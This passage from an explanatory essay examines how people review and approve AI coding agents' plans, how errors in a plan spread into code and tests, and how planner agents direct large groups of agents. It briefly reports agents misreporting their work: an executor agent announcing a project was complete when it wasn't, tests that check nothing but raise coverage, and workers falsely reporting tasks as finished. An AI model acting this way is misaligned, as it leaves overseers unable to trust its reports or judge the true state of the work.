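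However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may write nothing, so if the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as attentive. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that all the main agents received updates during the period.

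The data rule out some simpler explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so shorter changes do not explain the rise in approvals of agents' code. Reviewers also had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of code by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The increase for agents' code followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar, which is some evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would raise the quality of the code they reviewed.

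Even at the end of the period, reviewers approved well under half of the agents' work, so most of them were not rubber-stamping. The trend is still concerning because habituation and justified confidence look the same until a serious error occurs.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that, of 364 merged pull requests by agents, 288 (79.1%) showed no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. Reviewers had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have corrected the agent before opening the pull request, where the researchers couldn't see it, so the gap probably doesn't mean that they cared that much less. A public record with no comments, like a high approval rate, is compatible with both careful and careless review.

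### Drafting a plan together

In plan mode, people often help write the plans they review. Tim Kellogg argues in *Plan Mode Is A Trap* that this makes matters worse, because the person and the AI encourage each other towards complicated designs.

Kellogg formed the argument after giving the same practical interview to 10 to 15 job candidates, who had to build a small web application and could use any AI tools they liked. The more time they spent planning, the longer and more complex the building became. Kellogg calls the correlation "almost perfect", though the essay includes no measurements.

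Kellogg offers two explanations and admits that they may be wrong. The first is that a person and an AI can drift while planning, much as two copies of Anthropic's Claude model drifted into joyful spiritual language when Anthropic let them talk freely. The AI suggests something impressive, such as splitting a small application into five separate services. The person would have liked to build it that way if they had the time, and now that the AI does the work, there seems to be no reason to refuse. The second is that the AI doesn't know the field well enough. Clever engineers who don't know a field can't tell which problems never arise in it, so they design for all of them. An agent with wide technical knowledge but little idea of who will use the software is in the same position.

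The interviews are weak evidence that planning caused the complexity. Candidates who wanted to impress, or who found the task difficult, may have both planned more and built more. Some long plans might have uncovered real requirements that took time to meet. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to randomly assign people to plan briefly or at length, then have others rate the results without knowing which was which.

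Two experiments offer little support for the idea that drafting a plan with an AI persuades people to trust the plan. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit plans had less confidence in the planning than those who couldn't. This doesn't test the idea closely, because they edited the plans by hand and no AI praised their ideas. Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite plans at people's request, but found only a small rise in trust that could have been chance.

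Experienced developers also describe joint planning as a way to resist an agent's choices. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues would ask an agent, "why do you think we need two classes?" Another wrote the central piece of code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point. A third had learned not to leave agents alone on a project, because they would make an important technical decision in one part and contradict it hours later. The developers were describing their own good habits, and the researchers didn't measure whether the software came out simpler.

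The two groups differed in what they knew. The developers in those interviews were working on their own systems and often had a design in mind. Kellogg's candidates had an invented problem with no real users, and they tended to get stuck on the choice of technologies. This difference fits Kellogg's explanation about ignorance better than the one about mutual encouragement. Kellogg recommends telling the agent about the field before discussing any design: who will use the software, how reliable it must be and which parts tend to break. Kellogg also says the problem isn't inherent in plan mode.

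### When skimming makes sense

The practitioners who skimmed plans had a defence. Reading takes time, and if an agent can redo the work cheaply, it may be quicker to let it try. Suppose that careful reading takes *r* minutes longer than skimming, that it catches a serious error in a fraction *p* of plans, and that each error caught saves *c* minutes of rework. Careful reading saves time on average only if:

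*p* × *c* > *r*

One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that reading a skipped section of a plan would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If that section took two minutes to read, reading sections like it saves time overall only if more than one in fifteen contains a problem that would waste 30 minutes. Reading probably saves even less time on a prototype that nobody will depend on. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on demonstrations, while another approved every line of code for a larger system. Felder's practitioners likewise sent small changes straight to an agent and planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. People who adjust their effort this way are not necessarily over-relying on the agent, even if they approve some bad plans.

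Approving a plan after only skimming it is defensible if the reviewer already knows that the work is easy to reverse. Sometimes the request makes this obvious, as with changing the colour of a button. In other cases, the reviewer has to read the plan to find the step that can't be undone. Someone who skims a plan for tidying up a database could miss the line that deletes old records, and restoring the code afterwards won't recover them.

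People who approve a plan because they expect to inspect the result can catch only the errors that the result reveals. Reading code line by line works well for finding a faulty calculation but poorly for finding a mistaken assumption about who will use the software, especially when the reviewer treats the plan as a substitute for the code.

Reviewers find it hard to estimate how likely a plan is to contain an error. They find out if they read the plan carefully, but if they skim it, they find out only when the error later causes visible trouble and they trace that trouble back to the plan. If they blame bad code or bad luck instead, they will go on believing that skimming does very little harm.

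## How a wrong plan spreads through the work

Suppose an online shop promises refunds for 30 days after delivery. An agent planning the refund page writes that customers have 30 days from the order date. The person approving the plan knows the policy but skims the sentence, sees "30 days" and misses the error.

The agent turns the plan into tasks: store the order date, calculate the last day for a refund, and hide the refund button after that day. It writes the code for each task, then writes tests based on the same plan. One test creates an order from 31 days ago and checks that the button is hidden, and it passes. A customer whose parcel took 12 days to arrive now has 18 days to return it, and nothing in the project shows that this is wrong.

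A month later, somebody asks for an email that warns customers when their refund period is about to end. The agent searches the codebase, finds the function that calculates the last day, and reuses it. This is good practice, since two separate calculations could disagree, but it also means every customer gets the wrong date. Anyone who reads the project later will see that the code, the tests and the email all agree, and may count them as three pieces of evidence, even though they all rely on one sentence in a plan.

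### Tests that repeat the mistake

Tests catch many more errors when their author has information that the programmer lacked. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a language model write small Python functions from short requests that left out awkward cases, such as malformed input. A second model then wrote tests without seeing the code. Its tests caught 2 of 30 faulty functions when it planned them from the request alone, and 27 when it also had the full specification, written as an ordinary paragraph.

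Doubling the number of tests did little to make up for the missing information. The researchers had chosen requests with gaps, so the difference would be smaller for a complete request. They also hid the code from the tester, because a model that sees faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended. A coding agent that writes tests for its own work has already seen the code, so it lacks this protection.

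Writing the tests before the code helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, had an agent write tests for 455 missing functions from eight Python projects, then write the functions and revise both for up to ten rounds. Across three models, it completed 59% to 91% of the functions and did better than a standard agent with each model. In most of the failures, the function passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. Some of the agent's tests were too weak to expose the fault, and others checked for the wrong behaviour. The agent revised its work based on its own test results, so a misunderstanding that had shaped both the function and the tests produced no failing test to prompt a correction.

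A tester can avoid some of this by starting from the requirements. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two testing agents on 25 applications that other agents had built from written product requirements. Each testing agent stated rules that should always hold, then tried many inputs to break them. The first agent took its rules from the code, while the second started with the requirements and looked at the code afterwards. Of 169 likely bugs, the second agent alone found 56 and the first alone found 43.

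One of the bugs was in a chat application. The requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The server allowed this, but the setting that controls the button marked it as forbidden. Both testing agents noticed the conflict. The one that worked from the code suggested changing the server to match the button, which would have made the program consistent but violated the requirements.

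A language model judged which bugs were real, although people checked a sample of 25 and agreed with it every time. The method also depends on correct requirements, and Shukla and colleagues expect it to work less well when the requirements are sparse or out of date. If the shop's requirements said "30 days from the order", an agent that tested against them would treat the mistake as correct.

### An approved plan with a part missing

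The refund plan contained a false statement, but a plan can also cause trouble when everything in it is true. In *The Agent Did Exactly What I Asked And That Was the Problem*, Vankhede describes such a case from work on a mobile app built with React Native, a popular framework. The job was to create a single system that components across the app could use to announce events and react to them. Vankhede thought it would take an engineer at least two weeks by hand and hoped an agent could do it in two days.

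Vankhede created, reviewed and approved a plan. Neither Vankhede nor the agent noticed that it left out a class of passive components that the app loads only under certain conditions. The agent implemented the plan correctly and the app looked finished, but those components didn't update properly when something changed elsewhere. Vankhede found this by using the parts of the app that the plan had skipped.

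A reviewer could have checked every line of this plan against the codebase without finding an error. They would have needed their own list of the components that should react to events to notice the gap, and Vankhede says nobody had mapped what the change would affect.

The agent also put event handling in several places, so the same event sometimes fired more than once. Vankhede noticed this only after adding log messages. The agent combined Context and Redux, two ways of sharing data between components, in a pattern that wasn't in the plan and that Vankhede didn't want.

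Vankhede reported each problem as it came up, and the agent fixed it at once, adding new code on top of the old. When the conversation grew too long, Vankhede summarised it and started another, which worked for a while and then produced new faults. By the third day, Vankhede judged the app to be 70% to 75% aligned with the plan. The passive components would have stayed broken even if the app had fully matched the plan, because the plan didn't include them.

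The app worked by the end of that day, though Vankhede called it "Satisfactory, not clean." By Vankhede's estimate, the work took three days instead of two weeks, so the agent saved time despite the faulty plan.

### Building on an early mistake

Agents do worse when they build on work that is already wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add a series of features to the same program, agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Difficult projects, which can cause failures at every stage, could explain some of this gap, but it was nearly as large when the researchers compared runs at the same stage of the same project (72.6% and 29.0%). They also traced the failed later stages and found inherited defects in 72.9% of them.

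Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, isolated the effect more directly. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. In one sequence, an agent's first change split the input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. The agent reused that logic for the second change and failed again, although it succeeded at the same task when it started from the developers' code.

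The harm came mainly from earlier code that already behaved incorrectly. When an agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, the agent did about as well as when it started from the developers' code. This is encouraging for a team with reliable tests. But most of the study's tests came from the projects' developers, and the researchers checked all of them against the developers' solutions. If an agent writes its tests from a faulty plan, as in the refund example, passing them is weak evidence that the code is safe to build on.

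It isn't clear how often the first mistake occurs in planning. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) attributes 55.8% of agents' failures to task planning. In half of these, the agent made no attempt at a requirement. Flawed early decisions about architecture, which made later tasks impossible to do correctly, accounted for only 5.6% of all failures. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which follows agents through long sequences of changes, found that about 57% of errors began with faulty code aimed at the right target. The studies used different tasks and categories, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give no reason to assume that planning is always the weak point. In *SWE-Milestone*, a single early mistake of any kind could cause test failures in dozens of later milestones.

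### Nineteen reasonable additions

A project can also end up in poor shape even when each step seems sensible. In *Nineteen Features, Zero Architecture*, the programmer fffej describes writing a script that ran OpenAI's Codex in a loop, without human review, to build a retry library (code that repeats an operation after it fails). In each round, the agent chose the next feature, wrote a specification for it, and wrote the code and tests. The script merged the work into the main version if the tests passed and discarded it if they failed.

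The agent added 19 features. The library worked but was limited, and the usual measurements looked good. Functions averaged just under three lines, and the tests ran 80% of the lines of code. There was 14 times as much test code as product code.

Nearly every feature, however, had gone into one class, a unit of code that groups related data and functions. There were many ways to create an object of this class, each requiring a programmer to supply a different combination of up to 13 settings. Some of the tests checked very little. One set a time limit of 25 milliseconds, ran an operation that did nothing, and ended without checking any result. It would have passed even if the time limit had never worked, but it still raised the percentage of code that the tests covered.

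As fffej points out, the seventh feature was a reasonable addition to the program as it stood after the sixth. The agent began each round by considering what to add, but never considered whether the structure still suited the whole program. In fffej's opinion, a human reviewer would have noticed the overgrown class by the third or fourth round and split it up.

This was one run on one small library, and fffej calls it an unfair test because no real team would remove every check. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied the same pattern more systematically in *SlopCodeBench*, with 15 models and 36 problems. Each problem grows over three to eight rounds, and the agent must extend its own earlier code without knowing what will come next. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python code, which must then handle JavaScript and C++ and eventually three more languages. An agent that builds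 assumptions about Python into the whole program in the first round will have to rewrite a lot of it in the second.

The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 GitHub projects. On one problem, the main function written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, with almost identical code repeated for each of seven options. The comparison is rough, because a round in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a commit (a saved change) in an established project may alter very little.

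When the researchers told three OpenAI models to write a plan before coding, the code improved but still tended to deteriorate from round to round. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.29, on a scale from zero to one, but it passed every test in only 8.2% of rounds, down from 14.8%. No person reviewed the plans, and each could cover only the requirements known at the time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline a person who knew what the product would later need could have prevented.

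It is also unclear how much untidy code harms the agents that later work on it. Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage once the earlier tests passed, but they followed only two later changes, and the typical change was 17 lines long. The effects of a class like the one in the retry library might take longer to appear.

### Whether agents follow the plan

The agents described so far mostly followed their plans, but agents don't always do so. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, as it tried to fix reported problems in real projects. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a failing test, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests.

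The researchers compared eight settings. Besides the standard plan, they tried no plan, a plan without the reproduction phase and a plan without the validation phase. One longer plan added runs of the project's existing tests, and another added a written summary of the changes. Another plan put the patch before the reproduction, and in the last setting the agent received the standard plan again every five steps.

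They scored how closely each run matched its plan with a measure called plan compliance:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Plan order compliance (POC) is the largest number of phases that the agent first reached in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Plan phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and added phases together, so it falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

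In one run, the agent wrote a reproduction test before it had looked for the relevant code, then patched and validated. It completed all four phases and added none, so PPC and PPF were both 1. Three of the four phases were in the right order relative to one another, so POC was 3/4:

PC = (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has a PPC of 2/4 and a POC of 2/4, which gives a score of 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the score more than doing it at the wrong time. The measure records which phases took place but not how well the agent did them. A test that checks nothing, like the one in the retry library, would still count as validation.

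All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed only slightly fewer, because they had apparently learned a similar routine in training and mostly followed it. Overall, an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. When the plan omitted reproduction but listed the other three phases, these two models reproduced the bug less consistently than with no plan and fixed noticeably fewer bugs. They seem to have treated the list as complete, much as the agent on the React Native app built only what the plan listed.

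The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan left out validation. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with incomplete plans, but largely because it began to send commands in a format that SWE-agent couldn't read. Its results therefore reflect how easily the model was disrupted more than the value of the missing phase.

Even the complete plan sometimes did harm. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, and repeated runs suggested that this was not due to chance for 4 to 16 bugs per model. In these cases, the standard plan led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then repeatedly patch the code to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug. The models may also have seen some of the published fixes in training.

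Agents often overrode a poor ordering. When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small frequently reproduced the bug first anyway. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents favor a workflow that suits them over the prescribed order. This offers some protection against a clumsy plan, but it probably comes from habits learned in training, which help only with familiar kinds of mistake. Most programmers know that it helps to reproduce a bug before fixing it, but an agent could not know from general habit that this particular shop counts from the delivery date. Habits can also work against a good plan, since the other three models often skipped reproduction when the standard plan included it.

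Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as a run gets longer. On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average, though that comparison included only 31 problems.

The experiment tested models smaller or older than today's best on repair tasks where the problem had already been described. The plans covered how to work, never what to build. The results are good evidence that agents can follow a deficient plan and can also depart from a sound one, but they don't show how closely a current agent would follow a plan for a whole product.

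### Reading the plan instead of the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers configured agents in advance, planned with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

This was partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and partly because stepping in was frustrating. One developer found that agents didn't recover once they had gone off course, so the developer would stop them, rewrite the request and start again. Quick glances are riskier on long jobs, where an agent can make many decisions before anybody looks.

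After the agent finished, the developers often relied on its plan to find out what it had done, and the researchers cite five of the 17 for this. One looked at the plan and the end result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but the agent wrote the plan before starting work, so the plan records only what the agent intended to do.

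This habit can hide two failures. In the first, the agent carries out a bad plan. The refund page does what its plan says, so a developer who rereads the plan gets an accurate description of the program and still misses the mistake. In the second, the agent departs from a good plan. In the *WAYPOINT* study, some commitments in approved plans did not reach the code. One agent built the shared module that its plan called for and then hardly used it. A developer who reread that plan would wrongly believe that the program had a tidy structure.

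Measures that make agents follow plans more closely help with the second failure but can make the first worse. Frequent reminders of the plan might have kept the agent on the React Native app from adding its own mixture of Context and Redux. They would not have added the missing components, and they would have made the refund agent apply the wrong date more consistently. A plan compliance score doesn't detect errors in the plan either, since a perfect score means only that the agent did the planned kinds of work in the planned order.

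Many of the developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that with good enough tests, a team could "treat the source folder as a complete black box", but only if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure that the specification captured what the product manager or designer really wanted. Without those conditions, passing tests may not be an independent check on the plan, because the agent wrote the tests from it.

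Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement is useful evidence against a slip that only one agent would make, such as overlooking a file. But if the request leaves something out, both agents are likely to leave it out too.

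## What happens when AI planners direct other agents

In a large group of coding agents, most never see the request a person wrote. Each worker agent gets its task from a planner agent, and if the planner has misunderstood the request, the worker can complete its task perfectly without detecting the error. People also see less, because the planners create tasks faster than anyone can read them. At the peak of one of Cursor's experiments, the agents saved about 1,000 changes to the code every hour.

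### How Cursor came to use planners

Cursor's first groups of agents, which had no planners, worked slowly and avoided hard tasks. An agent had to lock the shared task file (reserve it for itself) before changing it, and agents often failed to release the lock. Lin reports that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three would have. Cursor then let every agent read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided hard tasks.

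Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the hard problems or for the project as a whole. The agents were also avoiding conflict with each other. A change to a central part of a program is far more likely to collide with other agents' work than a small fix at the edge, so each agent could behave sensibly while the project made little progress.

Planners changed this by deciding what the workers would do. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later post by Lin, describes several versions. In one, a planner set out the approach, an executor agent was responsible for carrying it out and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems. But every round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had started on the wrong approach couldn't change it until the next round. Cursor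 then removed the judge and had the executor do the planning too. The executor now had too many jobs, and it began to pause at random, write code itself and announce that the project was complete when it wasn't.

In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. When workers finish, they send their planner a report that includes any concerns and any departures from the task. The planner uses the report to decide what to do next, so the plan can change as the agents learn more. However, this version has no judge, and Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent meant to control the quality of work before it was merged, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The same agent now interprets the request and decides whether more work is needed.

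Planners did not stop agents from drifting from the goal during long runs. In January 2026, Cursor's agents still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. An agent that has worked for days relies on a growing record of its own decisions, so an early misreading can keep affecting later decisions. Cursor later had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and encouraged them to question assumptions at any point. A fresh start clears the notes but not the code, so the next planner still has to work with any poor architecture.

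### A web browser in a week

In Cursor's best-known test, hundreds of agents worked for close to a week to build a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

The programmer behind the blog emsh.cat got 34 errors when trying to compile the code for Cursor's browser (turn it into a program that runs), and found no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 saved. Cursor then fixed the problem and added instructions. On 19 January, the programmer Simon Willison followed them, got a working browser and was impressed. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly right, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button.

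Others judged the browser's engineering and were harsher. Oliver Medhurst, who used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, called it "definitely not a good browser engine" in an email quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He also found it bloated, because two independent browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines of code each. Cursor had presented the browser as a demonstration, and one of its engineers told Goldman that it was not a replacement for Chrome.

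The broken builds resulted partly from how Cursor ran the project. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole group, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a low, steady rate of errors and suggests a clean-up before release. This is a reasonable way to keep hundreds of agents working, but it means that a failed build is only weak evidence that the project has gone wrong.

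The more serious faults came from how the agents were directed. Cursor told them to implement the published standards for web pages, and they spent time on features that few sites use. They neglected speed until Cursor added explicit instructions and time limits. The first version was a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, and its architecture proved unsuitable for expanding into a full browser.

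Lin calls this "a failure of the initial specification", and says that agents will follow instructions to the end whether the instructions are good or bad. That is probably true, but it understates the planners' part in the failure. An experienced engineer with the same instructions might well have asked whether the browser would need JavaScript. People also kept improving the instructions during the project, so the week without human help came after a good deal of human correction. A later run had a list of forbidden libraries (ready-made code) and split the program into separate parts. The code was badly broken partway through, but the agents had it working again within days, which shows they could carry out a major change of architecture.

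The programmer behind emsh.cat, annoyed by the publicity, then directed a single Codex agent for three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the resulting browser had 20,000 lines of code and could also display web pages, while Cursor's agents had produced about 1.6 million lines. The two browsers had different features, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that most of the 1.6 million lines did little to put a readable page on the screen. Willison wrote soon afterwards on the programmers' forum Hacker News that there was still no compelling example of a large group of agents doing something worthwhile.

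### Twelve hours to build a fantasy game

Cursor changed its models, instructions and organisation along the way, so its results can't show which of these mattered most. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more systematic experiment. Groups of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could explore in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and each group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tested five Claude models and groups of up to 80 agents.

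They also tried three prompts. In the basic one, they told agents to form teams and work together. In the second, they listed the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, they named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. With all three, the games ran at speeds people couldn't follow, had interfaces that made no sense, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic gives no scores for the games, so the chief executive may have helped too little to notice. Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in this area and need "significant human direction".

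The models differed much more in how well they worked together. In groups of 80, agents using the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged only a small fraction because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents using the three newer models merged most of theirs. With the older models, the share merged also fell steeply as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents.

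Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by avoiding each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If *w* is the share of a file that an agent wrote itself, the agent's score across all its files is:

code sharing = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, which means it worked mostly alone. One that wrote 10% of every file it touched scores 0.9. Only Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high score and a high rate of merging.

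Better coordination did not lead to good games. Anthropic's chief executive agent, like Cursor's planners, could settle who did what, but it ran on the same model as the agents it directed and probably shared their idea of what makes a good game. The play testers were also agents, which can read a page in an instant, so a game that moves too fast for a person to read may not be a problem for them.

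### Why more copies of a model make a weak reviewer

Having other agents check the plan is an easy safeguard, but they may repeat the planner's mistakes, because agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

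When 18 of 30 copies of a model pick the same name, they agree mostly because they are copies, whereas the same agreement among people choosing independently would probably mean there was something special about the name. For the same reason, approval from ten copies of a model is weak evidence that a plan is good.

Suppose that 40% of the serious errors in plans are slips that a reviewer has an even chance of catching, and that the other 60% depend on facts missing from the documents, such as a promise to a customer that nobody wrote down. If *n* copies of a model review the plan and catch slips independently of each other, the share of serious errors that at least one of them catches is:

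0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

In a hypothetical example, one reviewer catches 20% of serious errors, five catch about 39%, and a hundred catch only 40%. Adding reviewers always reaches a limit like this if none of them has the facts needed to catch the remaining errors. Reviewers that are copies of each other also tend to miss the same errors, so five would probably catch fewer than 39%.

Dividing the facts among the reviewers does not necessarily help either. Anthropic tested this with a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options in a decision such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the facts that pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

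Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups had failed to share what they knew or to act on it. Groups of people have the same weakness. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and someone who knows something different may not press the point.

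In a software project, one agent may have read about a restriction in the network team's wiki while three others have read only the codebase. The first agent has to realise that the restriction rules out the plan, and then convince the others, who see nothing wrong with it. For most of the models tested, giving one reviewer all the documents would probably work better than having agents with different documents discuss the plan. The Mythos 5 result suggests that stronger models will narrow the gap.

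A planner also has to decide how far to trust its workers' reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have noticed contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A worker that wrongly reports that a task is finished can mislead a planner in much the same way, though worker agents don't usually intend to deceive.

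Reviewers built on different models should share fewer blind spots, although they would still lack any fact that nobody wrote down. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on a model's approval of its own plan.

### Two very long proofs

Large groups of agents have had their clearest successes in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents spent 11 days rewriting a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

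The agents made most of the plan themselves. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested what to prioritize, such as a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. The agents broke the proof into about 30,000 smaller theorems. They normally reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them, which exposed several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. On the fourth day, one agent found that the proof of a lemma (a smaller result needed for a larger one) depended on a result the project had rated as months of work. Another agent had expected the lemma to take days.

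Agents can review each other's plans usefully when the question has a definite answer that they can work out from what they know. For example, they can check whether a lemma is true, but not whether a shop has promised refunds from the delivery date, unless somebody gives them the policy. The agents working on Mazur's theorem were much worse at judging time than mathematics. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument, and they finished it that evening.

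In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with one lead agent, 999 helpers and no researcher steering them. Anthropic prompted the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and left the agents to organise themselves. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours and that their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. This is an impressive result for an AI planner, but the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones towards it), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. A grader also checked each proof they submitted.

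Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on a larger proof with more human direction. The proof classifies the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the original version takes up roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom gave the agents a blueprint to start from. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people.

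### A fixed goal and a mechanical check

In both projects, people set the goal and a computer could check whether the agents had reached it, but a fantasy game has no such check. The check accounts for a good deal of the difference in results because it also exposes mistakes in the plan. If a planner divides a theorem into five lemmas and one is false, Lean will reject every worker's attempt to prove it.

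Lean checked the human-written plans just as strictly. Most of the problems Axiom found in the published proof were minor, but 34 were serious enough to count as noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the project had to take a different route. The plan for the refund page had no equivalent safeguard, since the code ran without errors even with the wrong date.

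The same pattern appears in software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run. He set a clear test, which was that the compiler had to compile Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The agents worked without active human intervention and produced 100,000 lines of code that passed the test, at a cost of $20,000. One of Lin's experiments also had an easily measured goal, which was to make video rendering faster. A single long-running agent made it 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code.

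A fixed goal and a mechanical check are not enough, though. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem had both, but failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared map of which statements depend on which others. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where the platform was developed, says that the agents had also duplicated work without the map. The thousand agents in November managed with an ordinary database, but they ran on a newer model and had the 60 statements to guide them.

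They also knew the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Most software projects have no existing solution to follow as Wiles's proof was followed here. The agents working on Cursor's browser had copies of detailed published standards, but a browser can break many of those standards and still show a readable page.

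The proofs also came from much newer models than Cursor's browser, which was built with GPT-5.2 in January, and some of the improvement must be due to that. A fair test would give the same agents two projects of similar size, with a complete check for only one.

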